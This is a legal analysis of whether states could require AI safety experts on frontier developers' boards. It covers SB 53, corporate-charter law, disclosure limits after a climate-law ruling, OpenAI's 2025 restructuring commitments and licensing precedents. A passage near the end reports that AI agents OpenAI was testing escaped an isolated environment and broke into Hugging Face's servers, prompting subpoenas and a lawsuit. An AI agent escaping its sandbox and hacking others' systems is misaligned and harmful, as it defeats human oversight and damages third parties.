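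California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it has no rule about who sits on their boards. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing serious wrongdoing without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

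The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. The developer decides what those practices are. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

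The act mentions directors only in its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give employees who work on the most serious risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and must update each reporter every month. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This is the closest the act comes to setting duties for the board, but it does not require directors to vote, answer the employee or understand the technology. Delaware's fiduciary law determines what they must do after they receive the reports.

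SB 53 might still allow California to enforce a board requirement that a developer wrote for itself. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to have two independent safety experts on its board, leaving one of those seats empty could arguably be a violation. The company would have little basis for objecting that California had chosen its directors. But it can drop the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

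The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares SB 53 with two laws that follow a similar model, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the latter then awaiting the governor's signature. All three provide for published frameworks, incident reports and penalties. New York and Illinois shorten the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The comparison lists no board composition mandate in any of the three.

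The table covers the main duties in SB 53 and the duties the Future of Privacy Forum describes in the other two. The last row describes the hypothetical statute.

| Duty | Where it appears | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Conduct: the company designs its own safeguards |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | California, New York, Illinois | Conduct |
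| Submit to an independent audit | Illinois | Conduct: the auditor has no vote |
| Keep ownership information on file with the state | New York, Illinois | Disclosure about who owns the company |
| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | California, Illinois | Conduct |
| Share those reports with directors every quarter | California | Close to a board-duty rule |
| Seat two safety experts | Hypothetical | Board composition mandate |

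The Illinois audit is the closest substitute for expert directors. It brings in outside knowledge without affecting director elections, so the internal affairs doctrine is hardly relevant. Neither an auditor nor two directors on a board of nine can stop a release. But directors take part in the board's private discussions, have a legal right to see the company's records, and vote on whether to keep the chief executive. An audit law gives up those advantages in return for much less legal risk. A federal ban on state laws about model development, which some members of Congress have proposed, could threaten either approach.

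### Could California require disclosure instead?

California could let the nine directors stay and require the company to publish what they know about AI safety. Because such a law would not affect who is elected to the board, the internal affairs objection would be much weaker. The main obstacle would be the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak.

A law that compels noncommercial speech generally has to satisfy strict scrutiny. Courts are more lenient about laws regulating commercial speech, which is broadly speech connected with business transactions. They normally apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. An even easier test, named after *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), applies to some required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial.

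On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied these categories to California's climate-disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the opinion's estimates as reported in the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

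SB 253 divides emissions into three groups, called scopes, and the court treated them differently. The table follows Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

| Required disclosure | What it covers | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Emissions from sources the company owns or controls | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely valid |
| Scope 2 | Emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely valid |
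| Scope 3 | Other emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid |
| SB 261 reports | The company's own assessment of its climate-related risks | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid |

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority also relied on studies that found emissions reductions of about 7% to 8% where governments made this reporting mandatory.

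Scope 3 reports concern other people's conduct, and a company often has to estimate the figures from industry averages. The majority thought that such figures were too weakly connected to an investor's decision, and that California had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

SB 261 had a different problem because it would require companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to explain how climate change should influence their plans. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented the challengers, complained that the law demanded "speculative risk analyses" even from companies that had never spoken publicly about the climate. According to Morrison Foerster, the court regarded the reports as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject. The court suggested that California could encourage voluntary reports or regulate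 emissions directly.

The ruling is provisional. The judges decided only which claims were likely to succeed, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. The law has a severability clause, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The vote was two to one. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

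### What the climate ruling means for disclosures about boards

Under the majority's approach, California could probably require a developer to publish basic facts about its board, such as each director's relevant jobs and training, the members of any safety committee, and how many times the board discussed safety during the year. These are facts about the company itself, and they matter to investors at least as directly as emissions do, since shareholders vote on directors. OpenAI's private ownership would not necessarily exempt it. WilmerHale notes that the court rejected the challengers' argument that California should have limited emissions reporting to public companies.

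The state would have a weaker case if it asked whether the board had *enough* expertise, or how the risk of catastrophe should change the company's strategy. Those questions call for judgments like the ones in SB 261. Corporate governance rules often let a company ignore a recommendation if it explains why, but here requiring the explanation could be unconstitutional, because a company that had to justify the absence of safety experts might have to take a position on how dangerous AI is. California would be safer asking a yes-or-no question about defined qualifications. Questions about how customers use a developer's models would raise the problem that defeated Scope 3.

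California would also need evidence for its reasons. It had argued that climate disclosures would prevent misleading environmental claims. The National Law Review (2026) lists this among the interests the court accepted, but according to Morrison Foerster's more detailed account, the judges rejected it because the record did not show that companies routinely misled people. A legislature that suspected developers of exaggerating their commitment to safety would therefore have to collect examples. It would struggle to match the emissions studies, because there are few frontier developers and no agreed measure of their safety.

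Challengers could also use the ruling against SB 53. The act requires developers to publish some facts, such as their internal governance practices and whether outside evaluators took part in a test. But it also requires summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which involve predictions about a contested subject, and a challenger could compare these with SB 261's reports. California could answer that a developer sets its own thresholds, describes its own product and must act on what it writes, so the act regulates safety practices as well as speech. That answer seems fairly strong, but *Sanchez* does not settle the point. If California lost, it could still try to regulate the conduct itself, for example by banning the release of untested models, as the court suggested it could regulate emissions directly.

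Even a valid disclosure law might do little to change the nine-member board. Some developers might not file, just as many companies did not file under SB 826. Readers of a complete report would learn that none of the directors had worked on AI safety, but only shareholders with enough votes could replace them, and Anthropic's public shareholders do not have those votes.

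## What can the chartering state and the attorneys general impose, and can a developer leave?

Delaware could require safety experts on the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon simply by amending its own corporation law. The internal affairs doctrine would support the amendment, and Delaware would not have to satisfy headquarters tests or the limits on what one state may do to another's corporations. Money is the likelier obstacle, because companies pay Delaware for their charters and can reincorporate in another state. California has a separate power over OpenAI because a charity controls the company.

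### Rewriting a charter the state has already granted

Chartering states did not always have this freedom. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take over Dartmouth College, which the British crown had chartered in 1769. In what would now be called a board composition mandate, the legislature raised the number of trustees from twelve to twenty-one and let the governor and his council appoint the new ones. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled against the state because the charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

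Justice Joseph Story suggested in a separate opinion that a state could get around the ruling by granting a charter on the condition that it could change the terms later. Legislatures adopted the idea, at first in individual charters and then in statutes and constitutions that covered every new corporation. Lawyers call this the reserved power.

The Supreme Court accepted that the power extends to boards. New York had allowed the city of Rochester to choose four of a railroad's thirteen directors when the city bought shares, and later raised the number to seven, a majority. The Court upheld the change in *Miller v. State* (1872). In *Looker v. Maynard* (1900), it let Michigan impose cumulative voting on an existing company.

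Section 394 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets the legislature amend the statute "at the pleasure of the General Assembly" and makes each amendment part of every Delaware corporation's charter, unless the amendment does not fit that corporation's purposes. A requirement that boards include two safety experts would therefore bind companies that incorporated decades ago as well as new ones.

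The reserved power overcomes only the objection that a charter is a contract. Delaware must still respect equal protection and free speech, so, like California, it could not choose directors by race. A rule about directors' expertise would need only a rational basis, and under *CTS* a state clearly may regulate voting in the corporations it charters.

### Washington's rule for its own companies

Washington has already used its corporation law to influence who sits on boards. In 2020 the legislature added a section on gender diversity to the state's Business Corporation Act. Since 2022, a listed company has had to fill at least a quarter of its board with women or send its shareholders an analysis of how it approaches board diversity. The section sets no fines, but if a company does neither, a shareholder can ask a court to order it to deliver the analysis.

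The section covers only corporations chartered in Washington, so it applies to Microsoft but not to Amazon. The exemptions for smaller and newly listed companies do not apply to Microsoft.

Washington's law is much milder than California's SB 826, which imposed fines and didn't let companies explain instead of complying. But nobody can object that Washington is interfering with another state's corporations. The law could still face an equal protection challenge because it classifies directors by sex, though the option to explain makes it easier to defend.

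Washington could add a similar section on AI safety expertise. If the section kept the option to explain instead of complying, it would run into the First Amendment problem that *Sanchez* raises for compelled opinions about risk, so a plain requirement might be safer. Washington's law would bind one frontier developer. Texas could bind SpaceX in the same way, and Delaware could bind the other five, so three legislatures could cover all seven companies without testing the limits of the internal affairs doctrine.

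### How a company changes its chartering state

A developer that disliked its state's new rule could reincorporate. For a Delaware corporation, a conversion works like this:

1. The directors adopt a resolution to convert, which names the new state, and recommend it to the shareholders.
2. The shareholders vote. Since 2022 Delaware has required a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote. Before that, a direct conversion needed every shareholder's consent.
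3. The company files a certificate of conversion in Delaware, and files conversion papers and a new charter in the other state.
4. The new state's law governs its internal affairs from then on. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts, debts, staff and property.

Before 2022, companies that could not get unanimous consent instead set up an empty corporation in the new state and merged into it, which normally required only a majority vote.

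The vote can be a formality when one person or group controls it. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so they could probably approve a move too, unless the charter gives another class of shares a separate vote.

### What Delaware's judges will review

Reincorporating in a state where directors are harder to sue can leave shareholders worse off. In 2023 the boards of the travel company TripAdvisor and its parent decided to convert both companies from Delaware corporations to Nevada corporations. Nevada holds directors liable in fewer situations. Greg Maffei, who controlled both companies, had enough votes to approve the conversions. Other shareholders sued, arguing that he and the directors were protecting themselves from liability and harming the other shareholders.

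In 2024 the Court of Chancery declined to block the conversions but let the case continue under "entire fairness", a demanding test that makes defendants prove they treated shareholders fairly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Maffei v. Palkon* (February 2025) and instead applied the business judgment rule, under which judges generally defer to directors who act in good faith and without a conflict of interest. The court found it too speculative to count protection from lawsuits that nobody had yet brought or threatened as a personal benefit. The result could be different if directors were trying to avoid an existing claim or planning a particular deal.

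After *Maffei*, a board could probably move its company out of Delaware to escape a new rule on safety experts. The rule would apply to future elections, so the directors would not be avoiding liability for something they had done. Directors who moved the company while shareholders were preparing to sue them for ignoring safety warnings would have a harder time.

Delaware could make leaving harder, because its statute governs how a Delaware company converts. For example, it could again require a unanimous vote to convert and stop companies from leaving by merger. But founders choosing where to incorporate a new company would see that they might never be able to leave.

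### Is there an exodus to Nevada and Texas?

SpaceX and Tesla moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in July 2025 that it was leaving Delaware too, and urged other companies to consider doing the same.

*Dormancy and Delaware* nevertheless finds no substantial evidence of an exodus. It relies on the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who reported that the vast majority of Delaware corporations were staying and that alarms about departures recur in cycles. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are still incorporated in Delaware.

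The Fortune 500 figure would be slow to show companies leaving Delaware, though, because established companies rarely move. Delaware's share of new listings responds faster, and it fell by about 11 percentage points in 2025, but one year is too short to establish a trend. Of the two big AI listings of 2026, Anthropic has a Delaware charter and SpaceX has a Texas one. There is no general move away from Delaware, but the threat to leave is credible enough for its legislators to take seriously.

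### Would Delaware risk its charter revenue?

Delaware collects little from the developers themselves. Its annual franchise tax was capped at $250,000 in 2025, even for the largest listed companies, so the five Delaware developers would have owed at most $1.25 million in total. The greater risk is that the state's two million or so other entities would see an AI mandate as the first of many and leave. Delaware's budget depends heavily on revenue from charters, and New Jersey lost its lead in charters after tightening its law.

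Delaware seems to take the risk of losing companies seriously. In 2025, as companies talked of leaving, the legislature passed S.B. 21, which made it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals from lawsuits and limited the records that shareholders may inspect. *Dormancy and Delaware* cites the law as an example of the influence of the state's corporate lawyers.

Delaware's main corporate-law project on AI is also meant to attract business. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes a draft law for companies run by AI systems. Approved companies would join a thirty-month experiment under a state regulator, and their owners would get some protection from liability. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, saw the proposal as a way to earn more from charters and feared that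 it would encourage riskier models. The subcommittee behind the draft also has reservations about AI and wants to admit companies that would help Delaware residents.

Burns also saw pressure in the other direction. He thought a federal takeover of corporate law was what could end Delaware's charter business. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, had just demanded the state's documents on the draft, worried that it could shield AI companies from responsibility for reckless conduct. If Delaware's legislators believed that Congress would act after the next serious AI incident, they might see a modest board rule as the lesser risk.

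Without that kind of threat, Delaware is unlikely to adopt a board mandate for AI developers. If it did, the mandate would most plausibly cover only the few largest developers, because other companies could see that it did not apply to them. A developer could still reincorporate in Nevada, but it would have to explain to customers and employees why it moved rather than appoint two safety experts.

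### Attorneys general and charitable assets

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors neglect its purpose, so state attorneys general can sue instead. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

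California's attorney general also supervises nonprofits chartered elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state. The California Department of Justice's (2025) memorandum of understanding with OpenAI cites this power and names OpenAI's nonprofit as an example.

California has used its authority over charities to regulate how their boards organize themselves. The Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires charities with more than $2 million in annual revenue to have an audit committee. No more than half of the audit committee's members may also sit on the finance committee, and none may be paid for their audit committee work (Grumbach 2005, *Whither Internal Affairs*). The state's attorney general took the position that these rules covered charities from other states, even those whose only activity in California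 was asking for donations by mail.

Grumbach counts committee structure among a corporation's internal affairs, so the act seems to breach the doctrine, but she doubts that a constitutional challenge would be simple. A court would first look for a true conflict between two states' laws. If Delaware has no rule on a charity's audit committee, a Delaware charity can follow California's rule without breaking Delaware law. A challenge would be stronger if the charity's only link to California were a letter to one donor, because California might then lack the significant contacts that due process requires.

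She objected mainly on policy grounds. Fundraising rules protect donors, and she saw no reason they should also let officials decide how a charity organizes its board. But she accepted that a second state's rules may be easier to defend for nonprofits than for businesses. Nonprofits do not depend on a national market in shares, which was the Supreme Court's concern in *CTS*, and often nobody but an overworked attorney general holds them to account. All the cases she found involved businesses, so the argument remained untested.

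California's courts have also overridden the doctrine. Grumbach cites *Louisiana-Pacific Resources*, a 1982 case in which the Court of Appeal required a Utah corporation to use cumulative voting because most of its business and shareholders were in California.

The objection is weak for the OpenAI Foundation, which has its headquarters and charitable assets in California. If the foundation's annual revenue exceeds $2 million, the act already requires it to have an audit committee. That committee checks accounts, not AI models, but the legislature could try to require a safety committee with expert members as well for any charity that controls a frontier developer.

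### What OpenAI promised in 2025

The two attorneys general got their terms for OpenAI by negotiation. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later acquired a business. In 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control over that business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, says the original plan would have left a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

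Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Bonta's office signed its memorandum, dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not go to court to oppose the plan. The attorneys general had leverage because a lawsuit could have held up the whole restructuring.

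The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is central to both documents. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require precautions or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the business's board but can attend all that board's meetings and receives the information its directors get. California's memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the business that gives the committee an effective right to approve safety decisions.

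On safety and security questions, directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the balancing Delaware normally expects of such a corporation. Under California's memorandum, the rule goes in the corporation's Delaware charter, and Delaware law governs the Foundation directors' fiduciary duties, so the parties avoided a dispute over internal affairs.

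The table compares other terms in the Delaware attorney general's announcement and California's memorandum.

| Subject | Delaware's announcement | California's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of the two boards | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the safety chair, stay off the business's board | The safety chair and, within a year, at least one other current Foundation director stay off it |
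| Independent directors of the business | No term listed | A majority of the board, and all members of the audit, pay and nominating committees |
| Notice to the attorney general | Before significant changes in corporate governance | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters move out of California |
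| Regular meetings | No term listed | Twice a year with Foundation directors and quarterly with senior people from the business |
| Headquarters | No term listed | Both stay in California, subject to directors' duties and the mission |
| Disputes | No term listed | San Francisco Superior Court |

These are the most detailed board terms that any state has publicly obtained from a frontier developer, but they have gaps. The Foundation can choose the business's directors only while it holds its special Class N shares, which its own board may decide to give up. The business's board decides which of its own members are independent. Most directors can still sit on both boards, so the people overseeing the business may largely be the people running it. Neither document requires any director to have expertise in AI safety.

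Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the changes that require 21 days' notice. The notice requirement does not let him veto them, but he reserved his other legal rights and could use the time to go to court.

### Did OpenAI promise to stay?

OpenAI has promised to remain in California, but it may leave if the Foundation's board decides that the mission requires a move, or if either board's fiduciary duties require one. The memorandum calls for 21 days' notice of any move.

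That promise covers the headquarters, not the charter, and the commitments Jennings announced do not include keeping the charter in Delaware. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) nevertheless expresses pride that OpenAI will "continue to call Delaware home". Reincorporation would presumably count as a significant governance change, so Jennings should at least get advance notice of it.

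Moving the Foundation's charter to Nevada would free OpenAI from future changes to Delaware's nonprofit law, but it would not end California's supervision. Bonta's authority depends on the Foundation's activities and assets in the state, and moving those would be much harder than filing conversion papers.

### The agreements after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice also subpoenaed the company, Baker reported in November (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).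 A subpoena only collects information, but what Delaware learns could lead it to enforce a commitment.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which can apply to companies with no connection to a charity. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

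Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press reports a claim under the 2025 memorandum, and neither attorney general appears to have publicly enforced the restructuring terms since the attack. Bonta had good reason to use other laws, since the memorandum sets no penalties. OpenAI also may not have broken it, because a safety committee with the power to stop a release can still miss a danger during testing.

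In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations for their regular meetings. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company "thwarted" his investigation and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. If the state proved that OpenAI had also withheld information for the meetings, it might have a claim for breach.

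A court order on testing would regulate OpenAI's conduct without changing its boards. OpenAI could agree to board changes in a settlement, as other companies have in federal consent orders.

### Why this route stops at OpenAI

No charity controls any of the other six developers, so an attorney general has no controlling charitable interest to protect. Anthropic's public benefit purpose does not make it a charity. Shareholders own it, and under Delaware's statute only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against that purpose. An attorney general could try to argue that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is charitable, but the trust's role is to choose directors, not to spend donated money on the public. If a charity owned only some shares in Alphabet, supervising the charity would not give the state control over Alphabet's board.

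Attorneys general can still use laws that cover every business. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers after the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general could make similar demands of Meta or Anthropic. Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers. That power also applies to companies without a charitable parent, but a judge would almost certainly refuse to dissolve a company the size of Alphabet over a vacant board seat because the penalty would be so disproportionate.

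## Can a state make board requirements a condition of a licence or a contract?

Even a state that did not charter a developer, and has no charity to supervise, could make board changes a condition of letting the company sell its shares or products there, protecting it in lawsuits, or giving it state contracts. The closest precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *Western Air Lines, Inc. v. Sobieski* (1961), in which California used its control over share sales to stop a Delaware corporation from changing how its shareholders elected directors.

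### The airline that wanted to drop cumulative voting

Western Air Lines began as a California corporation. In 1928 it set up a Delaware corporation, which offered its shares in exchange for those of the California company. The exchange needed a permit from California's Commissioner of Corporations, who regulated share sales. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Western Air Lines, Inc. v. Schutzbank* (1968), Western stated in its application that it would preserve cumulative voting. The commissioner granted the permit in 1929.

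With cumulative voting, holders of just over 14% of the votes can secure two seats on a board of 13. In April 1956 a minority group that included the investor William Bartman won two seats, although management had refused to show him the list of shareholders. The new board promptly added two more seats and gave them to the two candidates who had just lost. In July the board moved to delete cumulative voting from the charter.

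The commissioner, John Sobieski, told Western that it needed another permit. California's securities law defined a "sale" to include any change in the rights of existing shares, and he could refuse a permit if the terms were unfair to shareholders. In October, holders of 442,780 shares voted for the change, more than the 371,982 that Delaware law required, and holders of 199,810 voted against it. But 194,278 of the votes in favor came from proxies that Western had collected before it had a permit to ask for them and before it corrected misleading statements in its letter to shareholders. Without those proxies, the change would have had only 248,502 votes. Sobieski refused the permit.

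Western had strong ties to California. Its main offices were in Los Angeles, Californians held more than 30% of its shares, and it held the shareholders' meeting there. It also flew to a dozen other states but did no business in Delaware.

A trial judge ruled that the amendment was an internal affair beyond the commissioner's power. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 1961. It reasoned that Western was seeking the votes of California residents in California, even though the last step, filing the amendment, would happen in Delaware. The court also reasoned that a permit would protect nobody if a company could get it by promising shareholders certain rights and then delete those rights in another state. It accepted the commissioner's category of "pseudo-foreign" corporations, which are chartered elsewhere but conduct most of their corporate activity in California. It found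 no violation of due process or full faith and credit as long as the law treated foreign and domestic corporations equally.

Meanwhile, in *In re Western Airlines* (1958), the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to order an election until a California court had ruled, because an order would "merely sharpen the present clash" between the two states. Western filed its amendment in Delaware that July. In September the Delaware court ordered an election by straight voting, and the company went on electing directors that way. In 1968 the California Court of Appeal upheld the commissioner's refusal, and in *People ex rel. Sobieski v. Western Air Lines, Inc.* it ordered an injunction against straight voting. For about ten years, the company's elections had been valid in Delaware but had violated California law. The US Supreme Court later worried about this kind of conflict in *CTS*.

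*Sobieski* supports the idea that a state may attach governance conditions to a permission the company needs, but it is weaker support for a rule about safety experts. The commissioner was protecting investors from losing a right they already had, and his statute gave him no authority to protect the general public. The decision also predates *MITE* and *CTS*, and comes from an intermediate state court. The commissioner did not apply a flat rule either, since his office had issued permits to 12 other companies with straight voting, in cases where few or no shareholders objected.

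### How Congress closed this route for most shares

According to the SEC (1997), the federal securities regulator, about 40 states, including California, judged whether a share offering was fair. A state official could refuse an offering even if the company had disclosed everything. Some common standards concerned governance. One banned unequal voting rights unless the shares with fewer votes had better dividend or liquidation terms. Another required a majority of the independent directors to ratify important deals with insiders. A regulator applying the voting standard might have objected to the Class F share held for Anthropic's founders, although many states exempted shares listed on major exchanges.

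Congress ended most of this review in the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. The act, codified in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, bars states from imposing conditions on the sale of "covered securities" based on the merits of the offering or the company. Covered securities include shares listed on a national exchange and securities sold privately under certain SEC rules. The ban applies to "direct and indirect" state action, according to legislative history quoted by the law firm Milbank.

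A state therefore cannot require Alphabet to appoint two safety experts as a condition of selling shares to its residents. OpenAI, whose shares are unlisted, can get the same protection by using the SEC's rules for private offerings. States can still review some smaller offerings, but that power may shrink. Moore & Van Allen's *Acting Chairman Uyeda Suggests Revisiting the Role of State Securities Regulators* describes a proposal under which a company would have to register only in the state where it is headquartered.

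States kept their power to prosecute fraud. The California Court of Appeal (2007) held that California's attorney general could seek penalties from an investment adviser and a broker-dealer for allegedly inaccurate statements about covered securities. If a developer falsely told investors that its board included safety experts, California could sue over the statement, but it could not require the company to appoint such experts as a condition of selling shares.

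The 1996 act also has an exception that follows the internal affairs doctrine. States generally may not put conditions on the proxy statements and shareholder reports that companies file with the SEC, but the chartering state may.

The act restricts conditions on securities, so it does not stop a state from fining a company over its board or making a board requirement part of a licence to sell AI models.

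### Insurance and the consent of Congress

Congress can also give states power they would otherwise lack, as it did with insurance. For decades the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, so states could regulate out-of-state insurers with little interference. The Court reversed its position in 1944, which put many state insurance laws at risk. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, in which it declared that state regulation and taxation of insurance is in the public interest and that congressional silence does not bar it.

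The Supreme Court considered the act in *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946). South Carolina charged insurers from other states a 3% tax on the premiums they collected there, but did not charge its own insurers. Prudential, a New Jersey corporation, argued that this discriminated against interstate commerce. The Court upheld the tax because Congress had consented to it. The dormant Commerce Clause protects Congress's power over trade between states, so Congress can waive that protection, even for a tax that openly favors local companies.

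This consent helps a state impose governance rules on an insurer chartered elsewhere, but only if the rules regulate the "business of insurance". In *SEC v. National Securities, Inc.* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state law protecting policyholders meets that test but one protecting an insurer's shareholders does not. A requirement for independent directors could qualify if its purpose was to keep the insurer able to pay claims. State insurance commissioners have used this power cautiously. Their model rule on audit committees requires three-quarters of the members to be independent at insurers with more than $500 million in annual premiums, but it exempts insurers from other states.

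Congress could pass a similar act for AI, for example one letting the state where a frontier developer has its headquarters set qualifications for the company's directors. That would remove the Commerce Clause objections to the hypothetical California statute. The consent would have to be explicit, because in *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984) the Court required Congress to make its intention "unmistakably clear". After *National Securities*, the drafters would be wise to mention boards by name.

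Even with Congress's consent, states would still be bound by equal protection, the First Amendment and due process. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), the Court held that under equal protection, Alabama could not justify a higher tax on out-of-state insurers by its wish to promote local ones. The political obstacle is probably larger, since members of Congress willing to expand state AI laws would have to outvote those who want to limit them.

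### A safety committee in return for wildfire protection

California already has a law that rewards companies for putting safety expertise on their boards. Power lines started several of the state's deadliest fires in 2017 and 2018, and the largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. That July the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1054 (AB 1054), which created a fund of about $21 billion to help utilities pay fire victims' claims. It also created an annual safety certificate.

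To get the certificate, a utility must have a board safety committee whose members have relevant safety experience. It must also have an approved fire prevention plan, link executives' pay to safety, and report to its regulator on safety at board level. A utility without a certificate can keep operating, but it is much worse off if its equipment starts a fire. The table shows the main differences under the 2019 act for a utility that takes part in the fund.

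| After a fire | With a certificate | Without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the utility act reasonably? | The regulator presumes so until someone raises a serious doubt | The utility must prove it |
| How much must it repay the fund if it acted unreasonably? | Up to 20% of its equity investment in power lines over three years, unless it willfully disregarded safety | The full amount, with no cap |

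AB 1054 mainly concerns three large utilities: Pacific Gas and Electric, Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. All three are California corporations, so the internal affairs doctrine was no obstacle. PacifiCorp, an Oregon corporation that serves part of northern California, can also seek a certificate, but the act is not a real test of whether California may regulate the boards of companies chartered elsewhere.

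Utilities also depend on the state far more than AI developers do, because the state sets their prices and they cannot move their power lines. Even so, in a 1928 case discussed in *Sobieski*, California's highest court assumed that the legislature had not meant its utilities commission to control the corporate powers of foreign corporations, though an explicit statute overcomes that assumption.

This exchange would work for AI. If a developer's board had a qualified safety committee, California could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care when someone sued it over harm from a model. The company could decline the offer and keep its board as it was, so it would have trouble claiming that California had overridden Delaware law. But the presumption would make it harder for injured people to win their cases. If a committee met the formal requirements but did little, the public would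 be worse off than with no law at all, so California would need to check the committee's work before granting the protection.

### What a state may not demand

In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court reasoned that a state could exclude a foreign corporation entirely and could therefore admit it on almost any terms. It later abandoned much of that argument. In *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922), the Court struck down an Arkansas law that cancelled a foreign corporation's licence if the company took a case to federal court. It held that a state may not make a company give up a constitutional right in return for permission to do business, an example of the unconstitutional conditions doctrine.

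The Court has also limited the burdens a state can place on foreign corporations. In *Western & Southern Life Insurance Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1981), it held that any extra burden on them must be rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The case concerned a California tax on an Ohio insurer, imposed because Ohio taxed California's insurers heavily. The tax met the test because California wanted to discourage other states from imposing high taxes. A board requirement would avoid this limit if it applied equally to developers chartered in California.

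*Terral* is harder to apply to a board requirement because it is unclear which constitutional right the company would be giving up. If the Constitution gives corporations a right to have their internal affairs regulated only by the chartering state, as Delaware's supreme court believes, California cannot require a company to give up that right to get a licence. Without that right, *Terral* offers the company little help.

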